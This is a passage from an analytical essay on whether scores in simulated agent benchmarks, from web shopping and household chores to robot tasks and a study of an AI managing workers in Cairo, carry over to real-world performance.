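Wang and colleagues see compound actions as an advantage. In their example, an agent can plan to go to the kitchen without also planning to put a hand on the doorknob, turn it, pull the door, let go and walk through. That makes planning easier to study, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent could carry out the plan.

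Newer shopping benchmarks have added some of what WebShop lacks. *EComAgentBench* (2026) splits the customer's requirements across the request, a customer profile and answers to clarifying questions, so an agent that acts on the request alone will miss some of them. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes the field's move beyond finding and buying one product to tasks such as getting the best discount, comparing several shops and managing an account.

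*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) extends the task to a simulated year, in which an agent runs an online shop using 18 tools for jobs such as market research, bargaining with suppliers, setting prices and shipping. Each of 18 models ran the year five times. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs, and GPT-5.5 did so twice, as early as day 17, before it had received any money from sales. An early mistake can end the year in this benchmark, whereas a WebShop agent that buys the wrong product starts the next episode as usual.

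These benchmarks show that agents can do well on short, complete requests but struggle when the work is long or the request is incomplete, much as GPT-5.1 did far worse on the cooking benchmark Robotouille than on ALFWorld. Because the benchmarks are still simulations, they don't show whether a good score on the longer task would carry over to a real business.

### Simulated robots and real ones

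Robotics researchers have studied the link between simulated and real results more thoroughly. They usually rebuild a real set-up in a simulator and run the same control programs, called policies, in both. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Several projects, including SIMPLER, found that policies that did better in the simulation also tended to do better on the real robot.

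How well a simulation predicts real scores depends heavily on how well it is built. For one two-armed robot, scores from a carefully built simulation differed from the real scores by 7.0 points on average, while scores from one built with a standard open-source recipe differed by 17.5. That comparison covered only ten combinations of task and policy.

A study of Google's Gemini Robotics policies shows how the three claims can differ. The researchers tested the policies inside a video model, which generates what the robot's camera would see. The model predicted fairly well which kinds of unfamiliar conditions would cause the most trouble, but it underestimated the success rates. When the researchers searched the simulation for unsafe behaviour, they found some that they could reproduce on the real robot.

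Most robot results for language agents still come from simulation alone, and those results depend heavily on what the agent can see. Li and colleagues report on Embodied First Exam, a set of 1,156 simulated robot tasks from November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's full internal record and restart without limit. With only the robot's sensors and normally no restarts, it solved 30%. An ALFWorld agent works under conditions somewhere between these two. It can't read the internal record, but it is always told correctly what object is in front of it, and a "go to" command never ends in a collision.

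EmbodiedBench, which includes a version of the ALFRED chores, shows that even the choice of measure can change a ranking. On those chores, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed more subgoals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (67.4% against 65.3%) but fewer tasks (62.3% against 64.0%). Gaps this small may be due to chance, and both models date from 2024.

The programs that decide whether a simulated robot has succeeded can also be wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for such errors in 142 tasks from three robot benchmarks. They confirmed 61, spread across 49 tasks. In 40 cases the program accepted unfinished work, and in 21 it rejected a valid solution. In one task, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The program recorded a success while the gripper was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand, because it checked only whether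 the robot had received the command to let go.

Song and colleagues then corrected the programs and rescored recorded episodes, which changed 9.1% of the verdicts for one policy. ALFWorld's text version avoids this problem because the game's list of facts fully defines its world, so a mug listed as on the desk can't be anywhere else. WebShop has a problem similar to that of the robot benchmarks, since its scoring program rejects some purchases that a person would accept.

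### Building lamps in Cairo

Most simulated tasks begin with a researcher's idea of what the real task is like. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, started from a real attempt. In October 2026 they had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, manage two human workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it finished two.

Shops and workers caused some of the trouble. In 12 of 19 cases, a shop couldn't fill a worker's first request because the part was missing, unsuitable or in short supply. But the model's decisions caused more of it. The model bought one of the five phone stands that a shop had in stock and never bought the other four, so most of its lights had no stand. Taxis and a courier also accounted for about two thirds of the 3,045 pounds that the workers reported spending.

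Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts from the record. A language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. It works from a file of everything the workers saw, such as stock, prices and what shop staff said, with plausible values for things they didn't see. Setbacks occur about as often as they did in the real attempt.

| Agent | Lamps without a hint | Lamps with a hint |
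|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The hint is a one-page note that lists where to buy parts and who can wire them. In the real attempt, the model had no finished lamp by the end of the second shift. This result is compatible with a simulated average of 1.0, but one real attempt is very weak evidence about a success rate.

Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead without the hint, but GPT-6.1 Sol is far ahead with it. Ahmed and Khalil based the hint on GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, so it may favour that model. They never had Claude Opus 5.5 manage the real workers, so nobody can check either ranking against real results.

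Ahmed and Khalil's best evidence that the simulation resembles the real task comes from the agent's failures. In the 15 simulated trials without the hint, they judged that GPT-6.1 Sol bought too few stands or improvised poor ones in nine, and gave up looking for a scarce part too early in seven. Two language models that classified the same trials without knowing which was which found that the agent gave up too early in 14 of the 15. But Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that some of the resemblance comes from the simulation's design. Stands are scarce in the simulation because they were scarce in Cairo, so an agent that makes the same choices meets the same obstacles.

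Ahmed and Khalil also compared eight kinds of setback. For six, the simulated and real rates were consistent with each other. Long taxi rides were late in all 44 simulated cases and in four of six real ones. A worker's first request for an item also failed more often in the simulation. The comparison uncovered another error. Real technicians missed three of five promised times, while the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of theirs. Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how an agent would do with real workers.

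Their paper also adapts a standard result, the simulation lemma, that limits how far a simulated score can be from the real one:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

R is the highest possible score and H is the number of steps. Each ε is the simulator's error at that step, averaged over the situations this agent would reach in the real world. The error in a situation is the largest difference, over all sets of outcomes, between a set's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world.

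If the error is 0.02 at every step and R is 100 points, the simulated and real scores can differ by up to 20 points over ten steps, roughly the length of an ALFWorld chore. Over 50 steps they can differ by up to 100 points, so the simulated score guarantees nothing about the real one. If every departure from the simulation ruined the task, an agent that always succeeds in the simulation would succeed at the real task 82% of the time over ten steps (0.98^10) and 36% over 50 (0.98^50). An agent that can recover from surprises would do better.

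A simulation's errors matter only in situations that the agent reaches, so training can make the simulation less accurate for that agent. Ahmed and Khalil point out that a trained agent moves towards situations that the original real attempt never covered. In ALFWorld, an agent might learn to rely on a list of available actions, which no real kitchen provides.

### The case for cheap simulations

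Researchers who use ALFWorld, WebShop or ScienceWorld to compare training methods can reply that they don't need accurate success rates. They only need the better method to score higher. A cheap simulation helps with that because it can run thousands of identical episodes, whereas a live shop may change between the first method's test and the second's. Savadikar and colleagues make this argument for their copied shops, which each take a few hours and about $60 to build and can run 192 episodes in about 25 minutes.

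The ALFWorld results support part of this reply, since an agent trained in the text game, which takes little compute, did better in unfamiliar 3D rooms than one trained in 3D. But the reply also depends on the claim about rankings, which has the least evidence for these three benchmarks. The live WebShop tests compared very different agents, and the only two text-trained agents that Shridhar and colleagues tested in 3D were 30 points apart, whereas recent methods often win by one to five points.

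A benchmark also has to be hard enough for better methods to score higher. ALFWorld is no longer hard enough for strong models, since a simple script solves every unseen game, but it can still distinguish between methods for training small models.

Researchers could test the ranking claim by training several agents with different methods, ranking them in WebShop, and running the same agents on a sample of live requests with purchases disabled. SureSim, a method Li and colleagues describe, combines many simulated robot runs with a few matched real ones to estimate real performance. When the simulated outcomes predict the real ones poorly, the extra simulated runs add no precision, so the matched runs also show whether the simulation is worth using.

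The live sample would have to be larger than the 100 requests that Yao and colleagues and Ma and colleagues each used in earlier tests. At success rates of about 80%, two methods need roughly 490 requests each before a five-point gap between them exceeds the margin of error.
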